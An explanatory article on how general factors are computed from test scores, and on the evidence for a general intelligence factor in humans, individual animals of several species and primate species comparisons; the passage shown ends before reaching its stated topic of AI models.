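# Does general capability in AI models resemble the general intelligence factor found in animals?

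## How a general factor is calculated and what it can show

A general factor is a statistical summary of how individuals differ across a set of tests. Psychologists developed the idea in people, where someone who does well on a vocabulary test also tends to do well at arithmetic, remembering strings of digits and visual puzzles. One number per person can summarize much of that shared pattern. This factor is called *g*, and many psychologists mean *g* when they use "general intelligence" as a technical term. Researchers have since run the same calculation on mice, birds and monkeys that solve laboratory tasks, and more recently on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Models are tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score, and their general factor is called the general capability factor. Whether it is the same sort of thing as *g* in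 animals depends partly on the animals and the models, and partly on what the calculation can establish.

### From scores to a first principal component

Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared pupils at a preparatory school on six measures: their rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical talent, and how finely they could tell two musical tones apart. All fifteen correlations between these measures were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between tone discrimination and music. (A correlation of 1 means that two rankings or sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The sample was tiny by modern standards, with 33 children, and the figures for tone discrimination came from the 22 who took music lessons.

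Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for the finding that scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) formally defines it as every pairwise correlation being greater than zero, so a test battery (the set of tests that every subject takes) would qualify even if every correlation were only 0.05.

A made-up battery small enough to check by hand shows how one gets from scores to a factor. Five children take three tests.

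| Child | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Memory | Score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 7 | −1.47 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 8 | −1.13 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 6 | −0.68 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 10 | +1.81 |
| E | 80 | 35 | 9 | +1.47 |

The tests use different scales, so the analyst first standardises them by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every test a variance of 1. The analyst then calculates the correlations, which are 0.8 between arithmetic and vocabulary and 0.6 between memory and each of the other two. The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that varies most from child to child. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. Here the weights are 0.60 for arithmetic, 0.60 for vocabulary and 0.54 for memory,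 and the sum has a variance of 2.34, which is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the component's variance share is 2.34/3, or 78%.

A loading measures how strongly one test is related to the factor or component. For the component, it is an ordinary correlation, which here is 0.91 for arithmetic, 0.91 for vocabulary and 0.82 for memory. Memory has the lowest loading because it correlates less strongly with the other two tests. Its loading would probably be higher in a battery made up mostly of memory tests.

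All of these numbers describe differences within the group of children tested. Suppose a sixth child joins and scores 20, 10 and 4, far below the others on every test. The correlations rise from 0.8 to 0.91 and from 0.6 to 0.83, and the first component's share of total variance rises from 78% to 90%, although the first five children's scores have not changed. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, *g* is a feature of a population sample and does not measure how general any one agent is.

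### The common-factor model

Principal components require no theory of where scores come from. Factor analysis does, and *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) treats this as the major distinction between the two methods. In its simplest form the model is

score = loading × factor + specific part

where the score and the factor are standardised, each test has its own loading, each subject has one value of the factor, and the specific parts of different tests are uncorrelated. The specific part covers both skill peculiar to the test and plain measurement error.

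The factor is the only thing two tests share, so the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Revelle, in *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, remarks that a correlation matrix built this way looks like a multiplication table, apart from its diagonal. For the five children, loadings of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.67 reproduce the three correlations. The average of the squared loadings is the factor's share of total variance, 68%. The principal component of the same scores accounts for 78%, because it is a sum of the scores themselves and so includes some of each test's specific part. The factor accounts for 100% of common variance, the part the tests share, because the model has no other factor. To interpret a variance share, a reader therefore needs to know which method produced it and whether the denominator is total or common variance. The loadings depend less on the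 method. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) quotes the rule that the two methods give much the same pattern of loadings but noticeably different amounts of explained variance.

A weak general factor may mean that abilities are separate, or only that the tests were unreliable. A noisy test has a large specific part and correlates weakly with other measures, whatever the subjects' abilities. In a village school, Spearman found an average correlation of 0.38 between sensory tests and ratings of the children's intelligence. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised the estimate to 0.60.

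Unlike a principal component, the common-factor model can be wrong. Three tests are too few to show this, because three adjustable loadings can fit three correlations. Spearman's six tests give fifteen correlations but only six loadings, so the model can fail to make every correlation the product of two loadings. It almost fit his data, and he concluded that dissimilar mental activities were "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) recounts how larger and more varied batteries later produced correlations that a single factor could not explain. For example, two memory tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* predict.

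Psychologists responded with models that have several layers. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe the standard hierarchical model, which has individual tests at the bottom, domains such as memory, processing speed and verbal ability in the middle, and *g* at the top as whatever the domains have in common. In this model, *g* is related to each test only through that test's domain. In a bifactor model, each item or test reflects the general factor directly, along with a separate factor for its own group. The group factors are usually uncorrelated with *g* and with each other. Because the bifactor model has more adjustable parameters, it tends to fit a given set of data better, so a better fit alone is not a reason to believe it.

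### Why the length of the battery changes the answer

Suppose that *k* tests all correlate with one another at the same value *r*, with *r* above zero. By symmetry the first component weights every test equally. Each row of the correlation matrix holds a single 1 and (*k* − 1) copies of *r*, so the component's variance is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Every other component has a variance of 1 − *r*, as *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) also sets out. Dividing the first figure by the total variance, *k*, gives

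variance share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

The first term, *r*, is what a common factor would account for. The second is the specific variance that the component captures, and it shrinks as tests are added. *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (Akama, 2022) proves that, for normally distributed scores, the share converges to *r* as the numbers of tests and subjects both become very large.

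| Correlation between every pair | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests | Very many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 50% |

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.2, the first component accounts for 36% of total variance. With ten such tests, it accounts for 28%. The share falls only because there are more tests, and the subjects' abilities are no less general. Shares from batteries of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safer to use the formula to calculate the average correlation that a reported share implies. A share of 40% implies an average correlation of 0.25 with five tests and 0.37 with twenty.

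Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula is still fairly accurate. Using the average correlation as *r* gives a lower limit on the first component's share, and *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (2021) derives bounds that also use the spread of the correlations. For Spearman's fifteen correlations, which average 0.61, the formula gives 68%, and an exact calculation from his matrix also gives 68%.

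### Small samples and parallel analysis

The zero row of the table holds only for an unlimited number of subjects. In a real sample, unrelated tests still correlate a little by chance, and with seven subjects a chance correlation of 0.4 in either direction is common. Because the first component is defined as the weighting with the greatest variance, it picks up whatever chance correlations the sample contains. Björklund (2019), in *Be careful with your principal components*, warns that sample correlation matrices always yield a series of components of decreasing size, even where there is no structure.

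Random matrix theory gives the rough size of the effect. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) cites the result that in large tables of pure noise, with *n* subjects and *k* tests, the largest component has a variance of about (1 + √(*k*/*n*))². Dividing by *k* gives its share of the total variance, (1/√*k* + 1/√*n*)². Ten unrelated tests on forty subjects should therefore give a first component with about 22% of the variance, or slightly less because the table is small. That is not far below the 28% expected from ten tests with a true correlation of 0.2 between each pair. However, noise can often be recognized because its first component usually has both positive and negative loadings, whereas in a positive manifold they all have the same sign.

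Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, is the usual safeguard against counting components that arise by chance. In the common modern version, the analyst shuffles each test's scores among the subjects, separately for each test. This preserves each test's distribution of scores but removes any link between tests beyond chance. The analyst then extracts the components from the shuffled data and repeats the process many times. The first component of the real data counts only if it is larger than, typically, 95% of the first components from the shuffled data. The second is compared with the second shuffled components in the same way, and so on until one fails.

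In a small sample, the first component can explain a large share of the variance by chance. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven language models on five benchmarks 10,000 times, which removed any real relation between the benchmarks. The 95th percentile for the first component was still 58% of the total variance (2.9 out of 5). With nineteen models, it fell to 41%. So if a study of seven subjects and five tests found that the first component explained half the variance, that result would not be distinguishable from chance.

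Many analysts still use a looser rule and keep every component with a variance above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single test does. But 1 is the average variance, so at least one component will nearly always exceed it. In *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, a table of random numbers with 300 rows and nine columns has four components with variances above 1. Camargo (2022), in *PCAtest*, looked at 155 articles that used principal components in one publisher's journals during 2021 and found none that tested whether the analysis as a whole differed from chance.

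Parallel analysis can miss smaller factors when the general factor is strong. Shuffling preserves each test's full variance, including the part that came from the general factor, so the simulated noise is larger than the real noise and the threshold for a second factor is too high. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing, and they give the "overall ability" factor in educational testing as an example of a giant factor that can hide smaller ones. They propose subtracting the large factor and searching what remains. When a study finds one very large factor and parallel analysis retains no others, smaller factors may still exist.

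### The human figures

The psychologist Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations among the tests in every study. Deary and colleagues report that the general component in each study accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance, sometimes more. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as typical for the first principal component. Roughly 40 to 50% of total variance is a fair benchmark for diverse test batteries given to people of widely varying ability.

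By the formula, the 40% figure for human *g* corresponds to a modest correlation between tests, around 0.3. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) puts the average correlation between cognitive tests at about 0.30. At that level, the first component would account for 37% of total variance with ten tests and 44% with five. Shalizi's lower figure, about a third, refers to factor analysis, which leaves out the variance specific to each test, so it may not conflict with the others.

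The general factor's stability impresses psychologists more. If the same people take two different batteries, each made up of diverse tests, the two general factors rank them almost identically; Procopio and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.99. Algebra does not guarantee this agreement, and it can be much weaker when each battery is narrow. If tests within each battery correlated at 0.5 but tests from different batteries correlated at only 0.2, each battery would still have a general factor, but the two factors would correlate at 0.4. The data that Procopio and colleagues analysed show a similar pattern in the genetic influences on test scores. Seven largely nonverbal tests had an average genetic correlation of 0.59 with one another, and five reading and language tests had an average of 0.84. Across the two sets the average was only 0.32, which implies that their general factors correlate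 at only about 0.45.

Shalizi suspects that some of the regularity comes from how psychologists build intelligence tests, because they keep a new test only if it correlates with the old ones. In his simulated example with five tests, dropping the one that fitted worst raised the factor's share of total variance from 56% to 68%. This selection must account for some of the human figure. It is less likely to account for most of it, because Carroll's collection included studies by researchers who had said they found no general factor, and their tests also correlated positively.

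### Three separate claims

People who report a general factor may be asserting any of three things:

1. Scores correlate: subjects who do better on one test tend to do better on all the others.
2. One dimension summarises the scores: a single number per subject captures most of what the tests share, and little of importance remains once it is removed.
3. One cause produces the scores: some single property of the subjects makes them do well or badly across the board.

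That scores correlate is an empirical finding and could have turned out false. If every correlation is positive, the algebra guarantees a general factor with all-positive loadings, but nothing in the algebra makes the correlations positive. Deary and colleagues are therefore right to reject the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that *g* was a necessary product of the statistical method. Shalizi is also right that, when the correlations are all positive, a general factor of this kind follows "as a matter of algebraic necessity".

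For the same reason, finding a general factor shows nothing beyond the fact that scores correlate, and even a sizeable share of variance adds less than one might expect. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of total variance on average, and for 29% when no correlation could exceed 0.5. To support the claim that one dimension summarises the scores, researchers need to show that the correlations left after removing the factor are near zero, that there is no second factor even after allowing for shadowing, and that a different battery ranks the subjects in much the same order. Human *g* does well on the third test but only moderately on the first two, which is why researchers use layered models.

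Finding a general factor does not show that a single cause produces it. Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity that would explain why tests correlate, and one can accept the regularity while denying the capacity. In Shalizi's example, which uses ten attributes of car models, the leading factor rises with price, engine size, weight, length and horsepower, and falls with fuel economy. The factor is a good summary of the data, roughly "bigger car", but nobody supposes that a hidden quantity of bigness produces a car's horsepower and wheelbase. A single cause is at least plausible for mental tests, but so are its rivals, because many separate processes that overlap or assist one another can produce the same correlations. Deary and colleagues, who regard *g* as among the most replicable findings in psychology, still call the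 cause of the covariation a mystery. Choosing between one cause and many requires evidence from outside the correlation matrix, such as an experiment that alters one ability and checks whether the others change with it.

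## Evidence from individual animals of the same species

Researchers have looked for *g* in more than a dozen species by giving the same animals several tasks and correlating their scores. In laboratory mice, the best-studied of these species, scores correlate positively across tasks (a "positive manifold"), though usually less strongly than in people. The evidence for most other species is weak because the samples are small, many tasks are poor measures of stable individual traits, and swapping one or two tasks can make a general factor appear or disappear.

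### What an animal battery contains

An animal cannot follow instructions, so researchers build each task around something it wants, usually food. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave eleven tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one, a monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier for a piece of cereal instead of reaching straight for it. In another, the experimenter hid food behind barrier A five times, then hid it behind barrier B while the monkey watched, to see whether the monkey would still search behind A. Other tasks tested whether the monkeys could tell numbers or sounds apart, keep track of objects, solve a food puzzle or catch a raisin swinging on a cable tie.

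Researchers use a few of the same tasks across species. In discrimination learning, the animal learns which of two colours or places hides a reward. In reversal learning, the experimenter then switches the reward to the other option, and the animal has to give up its first choice. In a detour task, food sits inside a transparent tube, and the animal must go round to the open end instead of pecking or pawing at the wall. Researchers often treat detour and reversal tasks as measures of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive or habitual response. The raw score may be a count of trials or errors, or a time, and the analyst reverses the scale where necessary so that a higher score means better performance.

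These scores are much cruder than human test scores. A vocabulary test has dozens of questions, but an animal may get only one trial on a task or refuse to take part. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) describe raising 200 pheasant chicks and offering them nine tasks. Only 31 birds completed all 290 trials.

### Species with a general factor

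The most consistent evidence comes from Matzel and colleagues' work on laboratory mice, summarised in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024). The mice took five tasks, each aimed at a different kind of learning. Over several experiments, scores on all five tasks correlated positively with each other, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance. If the tasks were unrelated, the first component would account for only 20% in a large sample. Like people, mice that did well on the battery also tended to do well on separate tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that researchers call the mouse tasks diverse when they "are basically all spatial". If they are right, the factor may be narrower than general intelligence.

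The figure for dogs is similar. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) tested 129 dogs on seven tasks, such as getting treats out of a toy, remembering where food was hidden and offering new behaviours to earn a reward. They dropped the tasks on which a dog's score changed too much between sessions, and then the scores that did not load on the first factor. The five remaining scores all correlated positively, and the factor accounted for 30.0% of the variance. Bognár and colleagues call this a share of common variance, but their two factors together account for only 41%, so it must be a share of total variance. Their largest eigenvalue was 2.14 from five scores, which means a first principal component would account for 43% of the variance, at the top of the range for mice. That figure is partly a result of dropping the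 scores that fitted worst, as in Shalizi's simulated example.

The model that best fitted the dogs' scores was hierarchical, with one domain for solving problems independently, another for learning from rewards, and a general factor above both. With only two domains, however, a general factor only restates the correlation between them, which was 0.47. Better evidence for the factor comes from a discrimination and reversal test outside the battery, which Bognár and colleagues gave to 59 of the dogs. Dogs with higher general scores needed fewer trials to learn both the original rule (a correlation of −0.42) and the reversed one (−0.34).

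The tamarins' factor is much weaker. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the monkeys on each task and fitted a model with one general factor. Its loadings ranged from 0.25 for catching the swinging raisin to 0.54 for the task with barriers A and B. The factor accounts for 13% of total variance, which is the average of the squared loadings. All eleven loadings had to be positive, because the model calculates each one as the square root of a share of variance. A more informative test is whether the factor predicts which of two monkeys will do better on a task, and it did so in 64.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. When Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar procedure on 10,000 sets of random data, only 2.4% gave a higher figure. Tamarins therefore probably have a small general factor.

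Flaim and Blaisdell's study of 22 pigeons found a less clear result than its title suggests. The birds did four touchscreen tasks: learning arbitrary pairs of pictures, adjusting to repeated colour reversals, remembering a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecking a lit target quickly. The memory task gave two scores and the others one each, for a total of five. Some correlations between scores were negative. Midway through training, for example, birds that reacted faster tended to score lower on one of the memory measures (−0.49). The analysis produced two components, which explained 36% and 32% of the total variance, and neither had only positive loadings.

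When Flaim and Blaisdell left out reaction time, the four remaining scores all loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 to 45% of the variance. They left it out because a pigeon's reaction time combines decision time with movement time, and in people only decision time is consistently linked to *g*. But the picture-pair task loaded on the new component at just 0.25 or 0.16, depending on the stage of training, and two of the other three scores came from the same memory task. Flaim and Blaisdell also kept every component with a variance above 1 and did not use parallel analysis. With four scores and about eighteen birds, a first component of this size is not unusual even in random data.

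### Species without one

In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) expected to find *g* in 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert, but did not. They scored how long each mouse watched a moving laser dot, how many lids it opened to reach food, how soon it could reliably push its way out of a box, how well it learned and then relearned which of two doors was unlocked, and how it did on a detour task. No two tasks correlated significantly. The first component accounted for 20.4% of total variance, and the detour task did not load positively on it. With six unrelated scores, the first component would account for 16.7% in an unlimited sample and, by the random-matrix formula, roughly 24% with 143 animals, so the 20.4% is no higher than expected by chance.

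Part of the reason may be that the mice scored almost the same on some tasks. All but 13 of the 135 mice that took the escape task pushed the door open on each of their first three attempts, and a score that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. Mice that did well on the escape and detour tasks still lived longer, and mice that opened more lids died sooner, but the first component did not predict survival.

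Chimpanzees seem to have several separate abilities. Amici and colleagues describe a study in which Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees on 15 kinds of physical and social problems. A single factor was not enough to explain the results. Spatial tests formed one group, two physical and two social tests formed another, and the remaining tests belonged to neither.

Amici and colleagues analysed 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks. The tasks covered inhibition, short- and long-term memory, tracking food as cups changed places, and pulling in the cloth or string that had food on it. Stable differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4% of total variance, even when the model allowed an individual to be good in one domain and poor in another. This is weak evidence against *g*, because 66% of the variance in the best model was error. Each animal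 had only one to ten trials on most tasks, too few to measure an individual well. Amici and colleagues accept that studies with more animals might find larger individual differences.

Researchers disagree about whether cleaner fish have a general intelligence factor because they calculate it differently. Aellen and colleagues (2022) tested 69 wild-caught females on reversal learning, a detour task and a choice between quantities. The three components of the scores accounted for 38.5%, 32.8% and 28.7% of total variance, close to the even split that unrelated tasks would give, and the quantity task loaded negatively on the largest component. They concluded that the species has no general factor. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) disagreed in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*. They replaced the largest component with a plain average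 of each fish's ranks, and used each task's correlation with that average as its loading. Every loading was positive, and the new factor accounted for 29.9% of the variance with three tasks and 19.3% when they added a fourth.

However, any task tends to correlate with an average that includes it. If *k* tasks are uncorrelated, the squared correlation of each with their average is 1/*k*, which is 33% for three tasks and 25% for four. The reanalysis produced less than that, so the fish's scores on different tasks must have been slightly negatively correlated on average. Woodley of Menie and colleagues advise caution because their factor accounts for less variance than a single task does, but their figures support Aellen and colleagues' conclusion.

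### How the choice of tasks decides the result

The 31 pheasants grew up in identical conditions, which removes one common source of differences between animals. Their nine tasks included two versions each of colour learning and colour reversal, with only the colours changed between versions. Two other tasks tested motor skill by having the birds get mealworms out from under layers of paper and catch a mealworm moving jerkily on a clock hand. With all nine tasks, the first factor accounted for 24% of the variance and failed parallel analysis. The 36 correlations between tasks averaged only 0.03.

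van Horik and colleagues then repeated the analysis for every possible set of six tasks, which makes 84 batteries. In 14 of them a single factor passed parallel analysis, with 28.6 to 35.5% of the variance. Other researchers have reported similar shares in mice and birds as evidence of *g*.

All 14 batteries that gave a significant factor include both motor tasks and the first colour reversal, which correlated with the motor tasks at 0.37 and 0.41. Only 20 of the 84 batteries contain all three tasks. In eight of the 14, the detour task had a strong negative loading, so birds with high factor scores were worse at holding back from pecking at the transparent tube. Every task loaded positively in only four of the 14. Only one met the usual statistical requirements for factor analysis, and the factor reproduced the observed correlations poorly in all 14.

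A researcher could have reported *g* in pheasants after using one of those 14 batteries, but would have reported that pheasants lack it after using any of the other 70. Human *g* depends much less on the choice of tasks, as long as the batteries are diverse.

### Pooling the studies

Because these batteries differ in length, the table gives the average correlation between scores as well as the variance share. Where possible, the average is calculated from the published correlations or loadings. The other averages come from the variance-share formula, which gives an upper limit. The mouse figures are treated as shares from principal components.

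| Animals | Number | Scores | Share of total variance | Average correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mice | several samples | 5 | 38–43% | at most 0.23–0.29 |
| Dogs | 129 | 5 | 43% | at most 0.29 |
| Pigeons | 22 | 5 | 36% | 0.13–0.16 |
| Tamarins | 22 | 11 | 13% (factor, not component) | 0.12 |
| Wild striped mice | 143 | 6 | 20% | at most 0.04 |
| Pheasants | 31 | 9 | 24% | 0.03 |
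| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | 38.5% | about 0 |

A single factor explains the same share of the variance in the cleaner fish as in some of the laboratory mice, even though the fish's scores on different tasks are unrelated, because the fish took only three tasks. Only the mice and dogs have an average correlation between tasks near the human average of about 0.30.

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), a meta-analysis by Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, took this approach on a larger scale. It pooled correlations between hundreds of pairs of tasks and found a low average correlation. Poirier and colleagues also argue that principal components and similar ways of reducing many scores to a few can mislead when misapplied. They recommend mixed models, which can separate lasting differences between individuals from the variation in one individual's repeated scores, and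 estimate how the lasting differences correlate across tasks. In their example, which used data on how the animals were related, a mixed model revealed genetic links between abilities that a summary factor would have hidden.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from much of the same literature. They averaged the first factor's share of the variance over 12 species, weighting by sample size, and got 30%. This conflicts with Poirier and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because a 30% share implies a low average correlation between tasks, about 0.13 with five tasks and 0.16 with six.

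The 30% also mostly reflects mice, which make up 1,144 of the 1,595 animals and have a share of 27%. Shares for the other species range from 17% in an earlier sample of dogs to 65% in Australian magpies. One bowerbird species contributes only 11 birds. For pheasants, Woodley of Menie and colleagues entered 32.5%, the average of the 14 batteries with a significant factor. That average excludes the 70 batteries without one and the full battery, whose factor was no better than chance.

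Their main objection to Poirier and colleagues is that unreliable tasks make correlations look too small. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Inconsistent performance weakens the correlations between tasks. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.3, abilities that correlate at 0.5 will produce scores that correlate at only 0.15. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis by Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), used 44 studies of 25 species to measure how consistently individuals perform, both on the same task at different times and on different tasks meant to measure the same ability. The pheasants' scores on the two colour-learning tasks, which were identical apart from the colours, were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). The pigeons' scores on their third, fourth and fifth reversals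 correlated with one another at about 0.6 to 0.7, but were unrelated to their scores on the first two.

Low repeatability probably hides some general ability in animals, but it cannot account for all of the negative results. Correcting for low repeatability strengthens a correlation but cannot change its sign, so it would not explain the cleaner fish results or the pheasants' correlation of −0.42 between the detour and paper tasks. The correction also strengthens chance correlations as much as real ones, which matters a great deal in a sample of 20 or 30 animals.

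### The honeybee claim

The psychologist Christopher Chabris proposed a "Law of General Intelligence", which holds that cognitive scores tend to correlate positively across individuals, and he expected it to apply even to insects. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reports a general factor in two groups of bees. The factor accounted for 46.8% of the variance among bees that learned by sight and 52.3% among bees that learned by smell. The researchers compared these figures with 45.9% in a large meta-analysis of human studies.

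Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023) reported the data in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, but doubted that their samples could reveal a general factor. They scored bees on three learning tasks. The bees first learned that stimulus A gave sugar and B did not, and then learned the reverse. In a separate procedure, negative patterning, they learned that two stimuli gave sugar when presented alone but not together. The correlations between pairs of scores were 0.53, 0.42 and 0.25 for sight, and 0.60, 0.46 and 0.19 for smell. Because not every bee had every score, the effective sample sizes were 29 for sight and 21 for smell.

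The average correlations are 0.40 and 0.42, so by the variance-share formula the first components explain 60% and 61% of total variance. These shares are larger than the published ones, which come from factor analysis. With three unrelated tasks, the first component would explain 33% even in an unlimited sample and considerably more in groups this small, so the shares are less impressive than they look. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since a test of whether all three correlations could be zero gave *p* < 0.01 in both groups.

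The more serious problem is that two of the three scores come from successive phases of one procedure with the same pair of stimuli, so it is not surprising that they have the highest correlation. The second phase and negative patterning have less in common, and their correlations were 0.25 in 27 bees and 0.19 in 20 bees, neither of them significant. Each result is compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to one of nearly 0.6. In further experiments on bees in harnesses, performance in negative patterning had correlations of between 0.15 and 0.33 with the other scores.

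The factor is nearly identical to the score for learning A against B, which has loadings of 0.94 and 0.997. In the smell group, a single factor cannot reproduce the three correlations. It would need a squared loading of 0.60 × 0.46 / 0.19, or 1.45, and no task can share more than 100% of its variance with a factor. Bees that learned one discrimination well did tend to do well on two related ones, but calling this general intelligence goes well beyond the evidence. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues agree that the result needs independent replication and more tasks.

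### Explanations other than general ability

Even a solid positive manifold may have little to do with intelligence. A hungrier animal may work harder at every task rewarded with food, which would raise its scores on all of them. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues accept that motivation or motor skill could explain the bees' correlations. But Finke and colleagues kept only bees that returned quickly to the apparatus, which should have narrowed the differences in motivation. Banerjee and colleagues tested only monkeys that left their cages willingly, and used some rewards other than food. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Selecting willing animals also makes the sample less typical of the species. Pheasants that were quick to eat a free mealworm, for example, were more likely to take part in tests.

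Fear of novelty could have the same effect, because almost every task involves a strange object or room, and a timid animal will be slow to approach it. Among the dogs, general scores correlated at 0.47 with activity in an unfamiliar room and at 0.46 with a preference for new objects. Bognár and colleagues see this as support for the factor because exploration goes with faster learning in many species and resembles openness to experience, the personality trait most closely linked to IQ in people. But the same correlations would appear if timid dogs were equally clever and only more hesitant. The evidence from mice is more helpful. Mice that explore more also learn better in general, and Matzel and colleagues reported in 2006 that this was true regardless of how strongly the animals reacted to stress.

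Age is easier to check, and removing its effect from the dogs' scores lowered the factor's share only from 30.0% to 28.1%. Age differences are therefore not the main cause of the dogs' positive manifold. Age may matter more in the pigeons, which were between 1 and 18 years old. Older birds scored lower on the component that combined picture pairs with reaction time, with correlations of −0.66 and −0.59 at the two stages of training.

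Associative learning, the ability to connect a cue with an outcome, is harder to rule out because so many animal tasks depend on it. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) analysed results from 111 pheasants that completed two colour-learning tasks and the reversal of each. A single factor passed parallel analysis and accounted for 36% of the variance. They called it *a*, for associative learning, rather than *g*, because all four tasks required the same basic process. Although the average correlation was only 0.13, the factor's share of the variance was above the 30% that Rochais and colleagues treat as the threshold for *g*. A battery of tasks that look different but all depend on associative learning could pass the same threshold.

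Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that associative learning may be part of general ability rather than an alternative to it. In people, IQ is unrelated to learning which one picture earns a reward, but it correlates with learning three responses to each of several cue words, and the correlation grows as the task gets harder. A simple discrimination may be as demanding as the word task for an animal that has never seen a touchscreen or a coloured well. To tell *a* from *g*, researchers would need batteries in which several tasks involve little or no associative learning. The mouse and dog results partly meet this need, because mice's performance on the learning battery also correlates with working memory, and the dogs' factor includes a score for remembering where food was hidden. The honeybee battery has no such task.

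## Evidence from comparisons between species

A lemur and a chimpanzee differ far more in ability than two lemurs usually do, so a general factor should be easier to find by comparing species than by comparing individuals. Comparisons of primate species support this. Species that score high for one kind of behaviour tend to score high for others, and the correlations are about twice as strong as those between human mental tests. However, a factor found across species may not exist among individuals of the same species.

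### How a species-level factor is built

Researchers calculate a species-level factor, *G*, in the same way as *g*, but from a table with one row per species instead of one per animal. The scores come from either laboratory tests or counts of reported behaviour. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews studies of both kinds.

Deaner and colleagues (2006) pooled published laboratory experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. The experiments covered nine kinds of task, including detours, reversal learning, tool use and keeping track of a hidden object as it moves. Their model gave each group a single level of ability and correctly predicted 85% of the rankings between groups. That figure is a rate of correct predictions rather than a share of variance, so the closest comparison is with the factor found in tamarins, which predicted which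 of two monkeys would do better 64.5% of the time. Great apes ranked above all the other groups. In a follow-up study, *G* correlated strongly with brain size, and total brain size was a better predictor than brain size relative to body size.

Reader and colleagues (2011) counted reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food such as nuts or grubs) in more than 4,000 articles published between 1925 and 2000. They took reports of a fifth behaviour, deceiving other animals, from a survey of primatologists. Across 62 species, one dimension accounted for 65% of the variance. It correlated with brain size, performance on laboratory learning tasks and Deaner and colleagues' *G*.

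Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, reanalysed largely the same reports for 69 species, so their study is not an independent replication. The loadings ranged from 0.69 for deception to 0.91 for tool use, and the factor accounted for 61.7% of what they call "reliable variance". Their other figures show that this must be a share of total variance. The five counts together had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88. For five measures with an average correlation of *r*,

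reliability = 5*r* / (1 + 4*r*)

which gives an *r* of about 0.6, twice the human average. A common factor should therefore account for about 60% of total variance, and a first principal component for about 68%. Five unrelated counts on 69 species would typically give a first component of about 28%.

### Research effort and unfair tests

People have studied chimpanzees far more than most lemurs, and more study produces more reports of every kind. To correct for this, Fernandes and colleagues predicted each count from the number of articles about the species and analysed only the difference between the actual and predicted counts. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues object that observers see more animals per hour in large groups, which raises the counts of all behaviours together. Differences in how visible the animals are make this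 bias worse. Earlier analyses that controlled for group size gave similar results, but typical group size is only a rough guide to how many animals an observer can see.

Double counting is less of a worry. A single report of a monkey discovering how to dig out grubs with a stick could add to the counts for innovation, tool use and extractive foraging. Reader and colleagues excluded such reports, which left 62 species instead of 69, and the factor was no weaker.

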